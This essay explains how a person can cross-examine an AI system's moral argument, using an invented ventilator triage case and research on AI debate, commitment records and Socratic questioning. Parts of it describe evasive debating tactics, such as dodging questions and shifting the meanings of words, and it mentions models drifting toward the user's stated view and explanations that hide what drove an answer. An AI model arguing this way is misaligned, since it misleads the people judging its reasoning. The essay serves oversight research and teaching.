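# How a human judge can cross-examine an AI's moral argument

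## Judging a moral argument when nobody has the answer

People ask AI systems moral questions and get reasons as well as advice. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. But liking an argument is a poor reason to act on it. One way to do better is cross-examination, in which a person questions the system about its argument, much as a lawyer questions a witness, and uses the answers to decide how far to trust the argument.

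The *judge* is the person questioning the AI system, and the *model* is that system. The judge could check the model's answer to a chemistry question against a *ground truth*, an independently known right answer, but moral questions rarely have one.

### The ventilator argument

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A hospital has one ventilator left and two patients who will die without it. One is 35 and the other is 65. With the ventilator each has a 60 percent chance of surviving, and a survivor could expect about 45 more years at the younger age and about 18 at the older. The hospital asks a model who should get the ventilator, and the model answers along these lines:

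> Either choice has the same chance of saving one life, so the number of lives gives no reason to prefer one patient. But the younger patient would gain more expected years of life (0.6 × 45 = 27) than the older (0.6 × 18 = 10.8). When two people have equal chances and only one can have a scarce resource, it should go where it saves more years of life. The ventilator should therefore go to the younger patient.

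The argument reads well and its arithmetic is right, but professional bodies disagree about the answer. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, reports that the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society puts younger patients first when clinical priority is similar, and that the Canadian Medical Association and Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee make corresponding suggestions. Belgium's Advisory Committee on Bioethics and Spain's health ministry reject this criterion, the ministry because it sees a violation of equal human dignity. Even the Australian and New Zealand society bases its position on "fair innings", the idea that everyone should get the chance of an average life span, rather than on the model's reason, the number of years saved.

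Philosophers are no closer to agreement. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, the bioethicist John Harris would give priority to people below a threshold age of 70 and treat everyone below it alike, so a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old would have equal claims. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* quotes a passage in which Frances Kamm treats a choice between one person and another as something a coin toss can settle.

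Survey data can't supply the missing answer, because a majority can be wrong about what is right, but it can help a hospital that wants public support. In the survey behind *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, respondents gave more ventilators to age groups under 40 and fewer to patients of 60 or older. Simulations can show whether two aims conflict in practice. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, an age-based protocol saved both the most lives and the most years of life, so a hospital writing a general policy may not have to choose between the two. The invented case forces that choice by making the chances of survival equal.

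The model may also have thought of points that the judge has missed. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write checklists of the points that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, and compared these with checklists by professional philosophers. Three of the strongest models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. On a set of 100 dilemmas, the models' lists also had more than twice as many points with no match in the other list as the philosophers' lists did. Text-matching software and another language model made the comparisons, so the exact ratio may be unreliable. Four small models also covered over 80 percent of the philosophers' points, which suggests that listing the points is easy and that the hard part is weighing them against each other.

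A judge can learn even less from fluency. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) studied 13 models and found that their output overwhelmingly used the language of the top two stages of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, where people reason from social contracts and universal principles. This is roughly the reverse of the human pattern, and it held regardless of model size. If weak and strong models all sound like moral philosophers, a judge can't infer much about the quality of a model's reasoning from how it sounds.

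A judge can also be misled by an argument in which every sentence is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the problem that the framing of truthful evidence can steer how a person reads it. For example, a model could truthfully write that the younger patient stands to gain two and a half times as much life, which favors the younger patient, or that both patients stand to lose everything they have left, which favors treating them equally.

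To question the answer, the judge has to separate its parts. The *verdict* is what the model recommends in this case, which is to give the ventilator to the 35-year-old. The *principle* is the general claim it gives as its reason, that between people with equal chances a scarce resource should go where it saves more years of life. A *commitment* is any statement the model has accepted and must then either stand by or openly withdraw. The verdict and the principle are commitments, and so is the smaller claim that the number of lives cannot settle the matter.

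*Consistency* means that the model's commitments can all be true together and that it gives similar cases similar verdicts. If the model went on to give the last dialysis machine to a 65-year-old over a 35-year-old, with the same numbers, it would need to explain the difference to the judge. *Correctness* means that the verdict and the reasons for it are right, regardless of the model's other commitments. A rule of always favouring the taller patient would be consistent but wrong.

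### The conclusion, the argument and the model

Someone who wonders whether to trust the ventilator argument may want to know whether the younger patient should get the ventilator, or whether the reasoning supports that conclusion. A hospital that plans to use the model again also needs to know whether the model will apply its stated principle to the next pair of patients. The answers to these three questions differ more often than one might expect.

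Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, gives a case where the conclusion stayed put while the arguments changed. Zohny had OpenAI's o3 model play a panel of six characters, among them a consequentialist, an intensive-care nurse and a disability-rights advocate, who debated how to share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. A second run replaced two of the six characters. Both panels chose the same rule: rank patients by prognosis, and settle a tie for the last ventilator by a lottery weighted towards health service staff and people from deprived areas. They reached it by different lines of argument and with different voting coalitions. So a judge who accepted the rule would still not know which arguments for it were any good. The agreement is weak evidence for the rule too, since one model voiced every character. (On the invented case the rule would presumably send the two patients to the lottery,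 against the model's verdict.)

Questioning tests the argument most directly, because the judge can see all of it. The judge can redo the sums, look up the life expectancies, and ask for the premise that leads from "saves more years" to "should get the ventilator", then challenge that premise. It has to be something like "a year of life counts the same whoever lives it, and nothing else, such as giving each patient an equal chance, counts for more".

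This method tests the argument the model presents, which may not be how the model reached its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's explanation can be plausible and still leave out factors that shaped the output. The paper therefore checks the explanation's content and sets aside its origin. That works for judging an argument, but it is less helpful to a hospital that wants to know what the model will do next.

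How reliably a model will apply its principle is a fact about its behaviour, so the judge can test it with more cases. Guessing is risky because a model's choices may not follow from its judgments. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a choice between two patients who needed the same treatment, one of whom had smoked, drunk heavily, taken drugs or eaten badly. The models held the patient with the unhealthy habit responsible for it about as firmly as people did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale). When allocating a kidney, most people then chose the other patient, while the models by default chose at random.

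One can think a patient responsible and still refuse to ration by blame, so the two answers don't plainly contradict each other. The models also agreed that allocating by behaviour would be unfair. But a judge who predicted the second answer from the first would have been wrong.

In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard ethical vignettes, where the morally relevant facts are already picked out. Such tests may substantially overestimate the models' ability, because the models don't have to find those facts among irrelevant ones. The ventilator case has the same limitation, since its relevant facts are already picked out, unlike those in a real intensive-care ward.

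A judge cannot check the conclusion of such an argument directly. Zhang and colleagues' scheme shows what a direct check would require. A person checks pieces of a model's claim, and a passed check counts as evidence only if it had a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim. In their example, a conference schedule must meet J requirements. If the organiser checks one requirement at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. If there are 20 requirements, and the organiser picks at random from all 20 each time and never misreads one, a faulty schedule passes 60 checks with probability at most (19/20)^60, a little under 5 percent.

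Nobody knows how to put such a number on a moral check. There is no estimate of how often a mistaken principle would fail a given test case, and Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model. Testing models at scale has the same problem. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), methods that score moral reasoning against a human ground truth do not carry over to settings where values legitimately differ.

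Questioning still bears on the conclusion, but only indirectly. If the judge finds that the life-years principle fails, the conclusion loses that support, though it could still be right for another reason, such as fair innings.

### One model or two

A judge may work alone with one model, as anyone does when asking a chatbot for advice. Researchers call this *consultancy*, after a baseline condition in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). If the model leaves out an objection, nobody will raise it unless the judge thinks of it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that language models are already highly persuasive in one-on-one conversations like these. The judge can instead preside over a debate, in which a second model argues the other side.

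*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one branch of a huge tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that, if both debaters are strong, this branch is good evidence about the whole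 tree. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They also offer an analogy from complexity theory. If a single model supplies the answer, a judge limited to quick checks can settle only problems in the class NP, whose answers are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

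The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits with known labels, and a simple classifier as the judge. The paper says one could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. It also asks whether people can be argued out of a moral sentiment that was wrong to begin with. In the ventilator case, if the two models' dispute narrows to how long a 65-year-old survivor is likely to live, a mortality table can settle it. If it narrows to whether extra years matter more than an equal chance, the question is simple enough to judge, but the judge has only prior conviction to go on.

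Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested consultancy and debate on 145 moral and other subjective questions, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The questions had no ground truth, so they could measure who won but not whether the judge was right. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand, which is mildly encouraging if a model's prior leaning is some guide to the truth. But when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated arguments as better when they went against the leaning of the model that wrote them.

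"Cross-examination" has a narrower meaning in the debate literature. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses it for one debater questioning an earlier copy of the other while the judge watches. A human judge can also ask questions, and does not have to end with a plain yes or no. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gave probabilities, so they could report low confidence when they had learned little from a debate. This seems sensible for moral questions too, although nobody can score the probabilities afterwards without a ground truth.

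### The order of questioning

The judge should pin the model down before testing it, because a principle that can shift under questioning will survive any test. The digit experiment lends this some support. With six pixels of the image revealed, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4 percent when the liar could adapt its story as the game went on. A classifier looking at pixels is a long way from a person weighing a moral argument, but the reason for the difference plausibly carries over. From there a judge would proceed roughly like this:

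1. Fix the claim. The judge gets the model to state its verdict, its principle and the facts it relies on, and starts a running list of its commitments. Does "more years of life" mean years of any kind, or years in good health?
2. Question the reasons, in the manner of the Socratic method. Why should years be the thing to count, when the two patients have one life each?
3. Demand verdicts on test cases. Suppose the 35-year-old has another illness that leaves five years at most. The principle now favours the older patient, and the judge can see whether the verdict moves with it.
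4. Ask the same question in other forms, with the patients in the opposite order or with different names, and in a new conversation where the model has no access to its earlier answer. None of this should change who gets the ventilator.
5. Ask for the strongest objection to the argument, then press it, and note whether the model answers the objection, gives up part of its position or merely restates it.

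## Preparing the examination and fixing the claim

Fixing the claim takes some preparation, most of it before the judge has read the model's argument. Someone who has just read that one patient would gain 27 expected years and the other 10.8 will find it hard to say what they thought a minute earlier. So the judge starts from the bare facts of the case:

1. Write down a verdict, a confidence and the main reason, then put the note away. For the ventilator it might run "draw lots, 65 percent, because each of them has one life to lose".
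2. Choose test cases by changing one fact at a time, and write a verdict beside each. For example, the two patients might be 35 and 37.
3. Draft the opening questions and take any opinion out of them. "Who should get the ventilator, and why?" will do. "Isn't it unfair to pass over the older patient?" won't.
4. Read the argument. Before asking anything, write down a second verdict and confidence.

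The sealed verdict lets the judge measure how far the argument moved them. It can't serve as a ground truth, since the judge may be wrong. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at first planned a similar comparison for the debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in 2019 and described in *Writeup* (2020). They wanted to compare how often judges were right before seeing anything with how often they were right after reading a single explanation. Nobody can count the right answers to a moral question, but the judge can still ask what moved them. A judge who goes from 65 percent for a lottery to 80 percent for the younger patient should be able to point to the sentence responsible. If it is the sentence with the arithmetic, that's a little suspicious, because the judge already knew both life expectancies.

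Barnes and colleagues also noticed that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true. An honest debater who could only attack this framework seemed to do worse than one who built their own case. The judge's note should therefore include a reason. A judge who has written "one life each", for example, has at least one alternative to counting years.

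Choosing test cases early also guards against bias. A judge who already likes the principle will tend to think of cases where it works, and one who dislikes it will look for cases where it leads to disaster. Some good cases only come to mind once the principle is known, and the judge can add these and mark them as late additions.

The judge keeps their own opinion out of the conversation because models tend to drift towards whatever view the user states. This also settles much of the order of the examination. A fresh session gives the model a clean start, but the judge doesn't get one: after half an hour of arguing, their questions will carry the argument in the wording. So the fresh-session tests come before the judge has revealed a view. (Some chat products also carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and the judge should switch that off.)

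The judge applies pressure last. If the model gives up its principle after the judge has objected three times, the reason may be a good objection or merely the judge's persistence. The judge can only start to tell which by comparing the new answer with answers the model gave without pressure.

### From prose to a list of claims

The ventilator argument is four sentences long and mixes factual claims, which a doctor could check, with moral claims, which nobody can look up. Its first sentence contains the factual claim that either choice has the same chance of saving one life, and the moral claim that the number of lives therefore gives no reason to prefer one patient. The judge gives each claim its own row, so that a correction to the survival estimates can't change a moral claim without the judge noticing.

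Next, the judge asks the model to define the loaded terms. The model's answers here are invented, like the case. The judge asks whether "years of life" means any years or years in good health, and the answer is that all years count the same. The judge then asks whether the chances are still "equal" if one patient has 60 percent and the other 58, and the answer is that anything within five percentage points counts as equal.

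The judge also asks how far the claim extends, because "a scarce resource" covers flats and university places as well as kidneys. The model replies that it meant life-saving treatment, and withdraws the wider claim. The judge then spells out the argument's unstated premise, that no other consideration, such as giving each patient an equal chance, outweighs the extra years. The model accepts it.

Finally, the judge asks what would make the model withdraw its principle. An answer like "new ethical considerations" is useless because no test case could meet it, so the judge asks for a concrete case. The model replies that it would withdraw the principle if a difference of a few weeks could decide who lives. The principle as worded has that result, since it sets no minimum difference. The judge doesn't need to point this out yet, but can record the model's answer and use it as a test case later.

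| Row | Commitment | Type | Status, and what would make the model withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ventilator should go to the 35-year-old. | Verdict | Stands, unless row 2, 3, 6 or 8 falls |
| 2 | With the ventilator, each patient has a 60 percent chance of surviving. | Fact | Stands, unless the doctors revise the estimate |
| 3 | A survivor could expect about 45 more years at 35 and about 18 at 65. | Fact | Stands, unless a patient's own prognosis differs |
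| 4 | The number of lives gives no reason to prefer either patient. | Moral | Stands, unless one choice would save more lives |
| 5 | Between people with equal chances, a scarce resource should go where it saves more years of life. | Principle | Withdrawn as too broad; row 6 replaces it |
| 6 | Between people whose chances are within five percentage points, a scarce life-saving treatment should go where it saves more years of life. | Principle | Stands, unless a few weeks' difference could decide who lives |
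| 7 | All years of life count the same, whatever the patient's health. | Definition | Stands; no condition given |
| 8 | Nothing else, such as an equal chance for each patient, outweighs the extra years. | Moral, unstated at first | Stands; no condition given |
| 9 | Both patients stand to lose everything they have left. | Concession | The judge suggested it and the model agreed |

Rows 7 and 8 have no withdrawal condition, which makes them obvious places to start when the judge turns to the reasons.

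### Rules for adding and withdrawing

The theory behind such records comes from the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* (1970) described argument as a game with rules. He gave each speaker a *commitment-store*. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *A dialogue model of belief*, that these stores "keep a running tally of a person's commitments" and need not match the person's real beliefs. This suits an AI system well, since the judge doesn't have to settle whether the model believes anything. *A dialogue model of belief* reports that many AI researchers turned to commitments because a programmer may be unable to work out what a software agent believes, but has a record of what it accepted in an exchange.

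Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, sets out rules for how speakers take on and drop commitments. A speaker becomes committed to a statement by making it, agreeing to it, or accepting other statements from which it clearly follows. Either side can challenge a statement by asking "Why?", and a speaker can drop a commitment by saying "No commitment". If a speaker has accepted both a statement and its opposite, the other side can say "Resolve", and the speaker must then clarify their position. Hamblin wanted to model Socratic discussions, in which the questioner leads the other party into an inconsistency. Caminada, in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, sees the same pattern in critical interviews and the cross-examination of witnesses, where sharp questions more or less force a person to commit.

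One of Hamblin's rules is too lenient for this purpose. It lets a speaker who is asked "Why?" give a reason, drop the claim or simply assert it again. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and the Dutch philosopher Erik Krabbe tightened the rule so that the speaker's next move must include at least one argument for the claim. The judge should use the stricter version, because a model can reword a claim so smoothly that the judge mistakes it for a reason.

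Withdrawal is harder to regulate. Krabbe (1999) points out in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* that a discussion gets nowhere if people take back whatever they like, but that a person who never takes anything back, even when faced with a cogent argument, is hardly reasonable. His solution starts by separating assertions, which speakers must defend if asked, from concessions, which they merely let the other side use. Row 9 is a concession, so the judge may build an argument on it but can't demand that the model prove it. Row 8 is an assertion, even though the judge worded it, because the model's own argument depends on it.

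Krabbe also holds that when a speaker withdraws a premise, the rest of that argument is withdrawn too. In his example, Peter says the fine skating weather will hold, because John says that the almanac says so. When Olga asks what good the almanac is, Peter gives it up and turns to some weather reports instead. It's then pointless for Olga to ask whether John is trustworthy, because Peter's claim about the weather now rests only on the reports. In the same way, if the model withdraws row 8, the argument from years saved goes with it, and the verdict needs a new argument. If the model had separately argued from fair innings, that argument would survive, since the rule covers only premises that work together.

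Krabbe's rule would also release Peter from the other premises of the failed argument, but the judge shouldn't release the model so easily. A model that corrects a life expectancy in row 3 hasn't abandoned the principle in row 6, and the hospital still wants to know whether the model would apply it to the next two patients. The judge should also ask for a reason whenever the model withdraws something, to learn what made it give in. Krabbe doesn't require an explanation, because in his account people who withdraw an assertion are giving in to their opponent.

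The judge keeps withdrawn rows in the table with a note. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) treats a retraction as a proposal to return the conversation to an earlier state, which the other party can reject. That seems the right way to treat "I never meant that". The judge can accept the new wording and still keep the old one on file.

Walton and Krabbe's model puts short, strict exchanges, with almost no retractions, inside a longer and more relaxed conversation. The judge can similarly let the AI reword its claim freely while they are fixing it. The judge then reads the whole record back and gets the AI's agreement, and any later change counts as a withdrawal.

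### How human debaters avoided being pinned down

A record is only as useful as the answers in it, and human debaters turn out to be good at giving empty ones. Barnes and Christiano's team staged debates in which one person honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. They settled on questions from a book called *Thinking Physics*, which are short but confusing to a layperson. One is about how the water level in a container changes as a floating ice cube with a big air pocket inside melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes. Early free-text debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

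Part of the trouble was that dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or complained that they were too vague to answer. In one exchange, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen with an uneven density. The other side asked what that meant, then asked a question of its own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections had been answered. This is a good reason to log the questions as well as the answers. If the judge asks whether 60 percent and 58 percent count as equal, and the AI replies with a paragraph about how tragic triage is, the question stays marked as unanswered in the log.

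More rigid formats stopped some of the dodging, but debaters then began shifting the meanings of words. Barnes and colleagues describe a debater who argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y must be true. But X has two meanings. Under the first, X is true but doesn't imply Y, and under the second, X implies Y but is false. The debater uses the first meaning when the opponent disputes that X is true, and the second when the opponent disputes that X implies Y.

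This happened in a debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but that doesn't show that the water will spill, because the air had also been taking up room below the waterline. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater had a few hundred characters to explain this to someone who didn't know the physics, and often couldn't.

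The same thing can easily happen with moral words. Suppose the model had written that the younger patient "benefits more" and should therefore get the ventilator. If "benefits more" means "gains more years", the premise is true on the numbers, but it doesn't settle who should be treated. It would settle that if it meant "has the stronger claim", but whether the younger patient has the stronger claim is what's in dispute.

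A research team made these observations in its own practice debates, in which one side was trying to win from a bad position. They don't show how often a chatbot dodges, and a model can be vague without meaning to deceive. Whether the vagueness is deliberate makes little practical difference to the judge, because either way the claim has no fixed meaning to test.

### Questioning copies that cannot confer

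Barnes and colleagues addressed this problem by letting a debater question copies of the opponent. Each copy dates from the moment the opponent made the claim, so it doesn't know what has happened since, and the copies can't communicate with each other. The debater may ask the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

Their worked example is about prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are indeed two, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, there is only one. A debater who hears the objection first can choose whichever meaning escapes it, but a copy of the debater from before the objection has to choose without knowing which meaning that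 is.

If a dishonest debater settles every meaning in advance, the error has a fixed location and the opponent can go straight to it. If the debater leaves the meanings loose, different copies will give different answers, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. A debater might also try to say nothing definite, but the opponent can then quote the evasive answer as soon as the debater relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues thought the method looked promising in several practical examples, but that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

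In theory, the gain from cross-examination is large. Irving and colleagues had shown that ordinary debate reaches the complexity class PSPACE. With cross-examination, debate reaches NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof may be exponentially long. For an input of 100 symbols, it could run to something like 2^100 symbols.

Suppose the dispute is about an enormous computation whose intermediate states are too long to write down. The dishonest debater can only describe the halfway state loosely, and can change what the description means to suit the challenge. It means a state that follows from the start if the opponent challenges the first half, and a different state that leads to the claimed result if the opponent challenges the second. Copies of the debater add power by preventing this. The opponent can ask them for single digits of the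 halfway state, and they have to answer as though the entire computation had been written out and could not be changed. The judge can then rely on spot checks of a proof far too long to read.

The mathematical result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can predict each other's answers, and that the dispute ends in a step the judge can check without error. A judge cannot check "Nothing else outweighs the extra years" in that way, however precisely the model states it. Real debaters can also get lost in arguments too large for either side to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

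*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" for a different procedure. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other identifies a single step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of s logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. A moral argument has no gates, and a judge working alone has no opposing debater to identify the wrong step. Still, the result is a reason to number the rows of the record, so that a colleague or a second model can object to a particular row.

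### Branching a chat

Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues invented substitutes for copying that work in human debates. In one, each side has two members, one of whom leaves the room at the start. If a debater suspects an opponent of tailoring an answer to suit the moment, the opponent's partner comes back, sees the debate only up to the original claim and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then has to guess which answer came from the returning partner, and a correct guess wins the debate. The team had not tested this scheme.

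Something close to copying is easy with a chat model, because many chat interfaces let a user go back to an earlier message and continue from there. The judge returns to the point just after the model gave its argument and opens, say, five branches, each containing the argument and nothing that came later. A fresh session wouldn't work, because the model wouldn't have seen the argument and couldn't explain what its words meant. In every branch the judge asks whether "years of life" means any years or only years in good health.

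If three branches say the phrase means any years and two say it means only healthy ones, it had no settled meaning when the model used it, and row 7 records a choice the model made only when the judge asked. The judge notes this next to the row and holds the model to that choice from then on. The judge can also use branches to catch a term that changes meaning mid-argument. If the model had written "benefits more", the judge could ask one branch why the younger patient benefits more and another why benefiting more should decide the matter, then compare what "benefit" meant in each.

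This falls short of the original scheme because a model's answers vary somewhat from run to run, so two branches may disagree by chance rather than because the model is being evasive. A branch also restores only the text of the conversation, so it may lack reasoning that the model did not display.

More fundamentally, Barnes and colleagues designed their rules to train models. A debater that contradicted itself would lose, so it would learn to settle its meanings in advance. A model in an ordinary chat isn't penalized when two branches disagree. Branching can therefore expose a claim whose meaning shifts, but it gives the model no incentive to fix that meaning beforehand.

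The judge is also a weaker questioner than the honest debater in the theory, who can tell which word to ask about because they know in advance how the opponent will answer. The judge has to guess, and may use five branches on "years of life" when the problem is in "equal chances". The judge also cannot assume that anyone in the conversation is honest, whereas the judges in the OpenAI debates could.

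Agreement between branches also has limits because they all run the same model. They can arrive at the same convenient reading without communicating, especially if the question reveals what depends on the answer. Asking "Does a year in a coma count as a full year?" can alert every branch to the objection. A judge who asks "Which years count?" reveals less and can raise the coma later as a test case.

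## Questioning the reasons

Once the record is complete, the judge can ask why anyone should accept what is in it. The oldest procedure for this comes from Plato's early dialogues, in which Socrates questions people about courage, justice and other virtues. Scholars call it the *elenchus*, from the Greek word for refutation. Citizendium's *Elenchus* sets out the steps, following the scholar Gregory Vlastos, with an example about courage:

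1. Obtain a thesis. Someone tells Socrates that courage is endurance of the soul.
2. Obtain agreement to further premises. The same person agrees that courage is a fine thing, and that ignorant endurance is not.
3. Derive a conflict. If courage were simply endurance, ignorant endurance would be courage and therefore a fine thing, which the person has just denied.

Socrates doesn't need to know the right answer, because he uses only what the other person has accepted. That suits the method to moral questions, but it also limits what the method can prove. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation*, Socrates infers that the other person did not know what they were talking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Shorter Ethical Works* raises the question of how he could establish anything firmer from premises that rest only on his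 partner's agreement. A contradiction also doesn't show which of the statements is false. Hugh Benson has argued that the method may do no more than expose confusion, while Vlastos thought Socrates had grounds for keeping beliefs that had survived many such tests. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) notes that Vlastos eventually conceded that his account fits only the *Gorgias*, so the three steps are one pattern among several in Plato.

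To try them on the ventilator argument, the judge can take row 6 of the record as the thesis: when patients have nearly equal chances, life-saving treatment should go where it saves more years. The judge then asks, "Which facts about a patient should never count against them in a decision like this?" Suppose the model lists race, income and disability, and agrees that some disabilities shorten life. Suppose also that two 35-year-olds have the same chance of surviving, but one has a disability that will probably shorten her life by ten years. Under row 6 the ventilator goes to the other patient, so her disability has counted against her. Row 7 doesn't change this, because it counts the years she would live in full but doesn't make up for the ten she would lose.

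The model might take disability off its list, narrow row 6, or argue that a shorter prognosis is different from the disability that causes it. Any reply goes into the record as a new commitment.

The judge asks an open question here because it shows little if the model contradicts a premise that the judge proposed and the model merely agreed to. If the model names disability without the judge suggesting it, the model can less easily dismiss the premise as a slip.

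Haslanger's *Socratic Definition and the Elenchus* lists, among Socrates' conditions, that people defend a thesis only if they sincerely believe it. Nobody can enforce this condition on a model. The commitment record lets a judge test the model's argument without knowing whether the model is sincere, but a hospital that wants to predict the model's next decision still needs to know whether the stated reason influenced the verdict.

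### Critical questions for common types of argument

The elenchus works only if the judge can think of a premise that will cause trouble for the AI's argument. Argumentation theory offers ready-made questions instead. In a 2008 book, Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno listed more than 60 common types of argument, called schemes, with *critical questions* for testing them. *Argumentation Schemes* (Macagno, Walton and Reed, 2017) explains that a critic who has no counter-argument ready can look up the argument's type and use its questions to find a weak point. Arguments of these types are defeasible, meaning that true premises give someone a reason to accept the conclusion for now, but new information can still defeat it.

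*Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) defines a critical question as one that points to a possible reason for rejecting the conclusion, or for doubting that the premises support it. Some sensible questions don't meet this definition. "How will the hospital tell the older patient's family?" matters a great deal to the hospital, but no answer to it would weaken the model's argument.

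| Type of argument | How it runs | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| From consequences | Doing A would have good results, so A should be done. | How likely are these results? What other results would A have? What justifies calling the results good? |
| From analogy | A was right in a similar case, so A is right here. | Are the cases alike in the respects that matter? Is the verdict on the earlier case well established? Is there another similar case where A would be wrong? |
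| From an established rule | A rule requires A in cases of this kind, so A should be done. | Does this case really belong to that kind? Does the rule hold for all cases of that kind? Is this case an exception? |
| From values | V is good, so an action that promotes V should be done. | Is V really good? Does pursuing V conflict with other values? Would the action in fact promote V? |
| For an exception | This case is special, so the usual rule doesn't apply. | What makes it special, and does that matter morally? Would the same excuse release cases that ought to follow the rule? |

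The questions on consequences, analogy and values mostly follow a list that Favero, Frases and colleagues adapted from the 2008 book in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025). The last question on analogy and the last on rules come from *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023), which applies schemes to mathematics. The other two questions on rules adapt that list's entry for arguments that classify a case. The questions on exceptions reverse the rule questions, so neither row uses Walton's own wording.

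The ventilator argument is an argument from consequences because it goes from "saves more years" to "should get the ventilator". It could also be read as an argument from values. Macagno and colleagues treat the two types as closely related, and report that assistants who label real texts sometimes find related types hard to tell apart. A judge in doubt can use both rows.

To test how likely the results are, the judge asks whether 45 and 18 years are averages for people of those ages or estimates for people who have just survived this illness. The model has no information about this, because the hospital supplied the figures. This leaves only a small gap in row 3, since the principle would favour the older patient only if the younger patient's prospects fell below the older patient's.

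The judge can also ask what other results the decision would have. The model's answer is that older people might come to distrust the hospital, but that one decision will hardly affect their trust. This is a fair answer about one ventilator but a poor one for a hospital that plans to use the model again, because always deciding such ties against older patients could well affect trust.

The judge asks what justifies calling the results good. The model's answer is that each year of life is valuable to the person who lives it. This explains why the 35-year-old has more to lose, but not why the hospital should choose by the size of the loss, given the model's earlier concession in row 9 that both patients would lose everything they have left. The judge has now reached row 8, the claim that nothing else outweighs the extra years.

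A second model can help the judge draft questions. Favero and colleagues built a system in which one small language model wrote critical questions about short passages from political debates and another picked the best three. It won a competition with 67.6 percent of its questions rated useful. In the team's own tests, software rated the questions by comparing them with human-written examples. It rated 62.4 percent useful when the system pooled questions written with and without the list of schemes, against 56.5 percent with the list alone and 57.7 percent without it. It could not rate about a quarter of the questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri suggest that pooling might help because questions from the schemes mostly probe the relations between premises, while those from language models more often concern evidence and the meaning of terms. Language models also produce many questions that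 aren't critical, so the judge still has to choose among them.

### Three standards for the answers

The judge also needs a way to tell a good answer from a smooth one. The philosopher Trudy Govier gives three standards. The premises must be *acceptable*, meaning reasonable to believe. They must be *relevant*, so that they bear on the conclusion. And together they must give *sufficient grounds* for it. Suppose the judge asks about row 8: "Why does an equal chance for each patient not outweigh the extra years?" Each of these answers fails a different standard:

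- "Because every professional body puts younger patients first." The premise is unacceptable, since the professional bodies disagree.
- "Because a death like this is heartbreaking for a family." That is true, but it is true of both families, so it is irrelevant to the choice between extra years and an equal chance.
- "Because the extra years would matter enormously to the patient who got them." This is acceptable and relevant, but an equal chance would matter enormously to the other patient. The answer gives one side of a comparison and no reason for thinking that side heavier.

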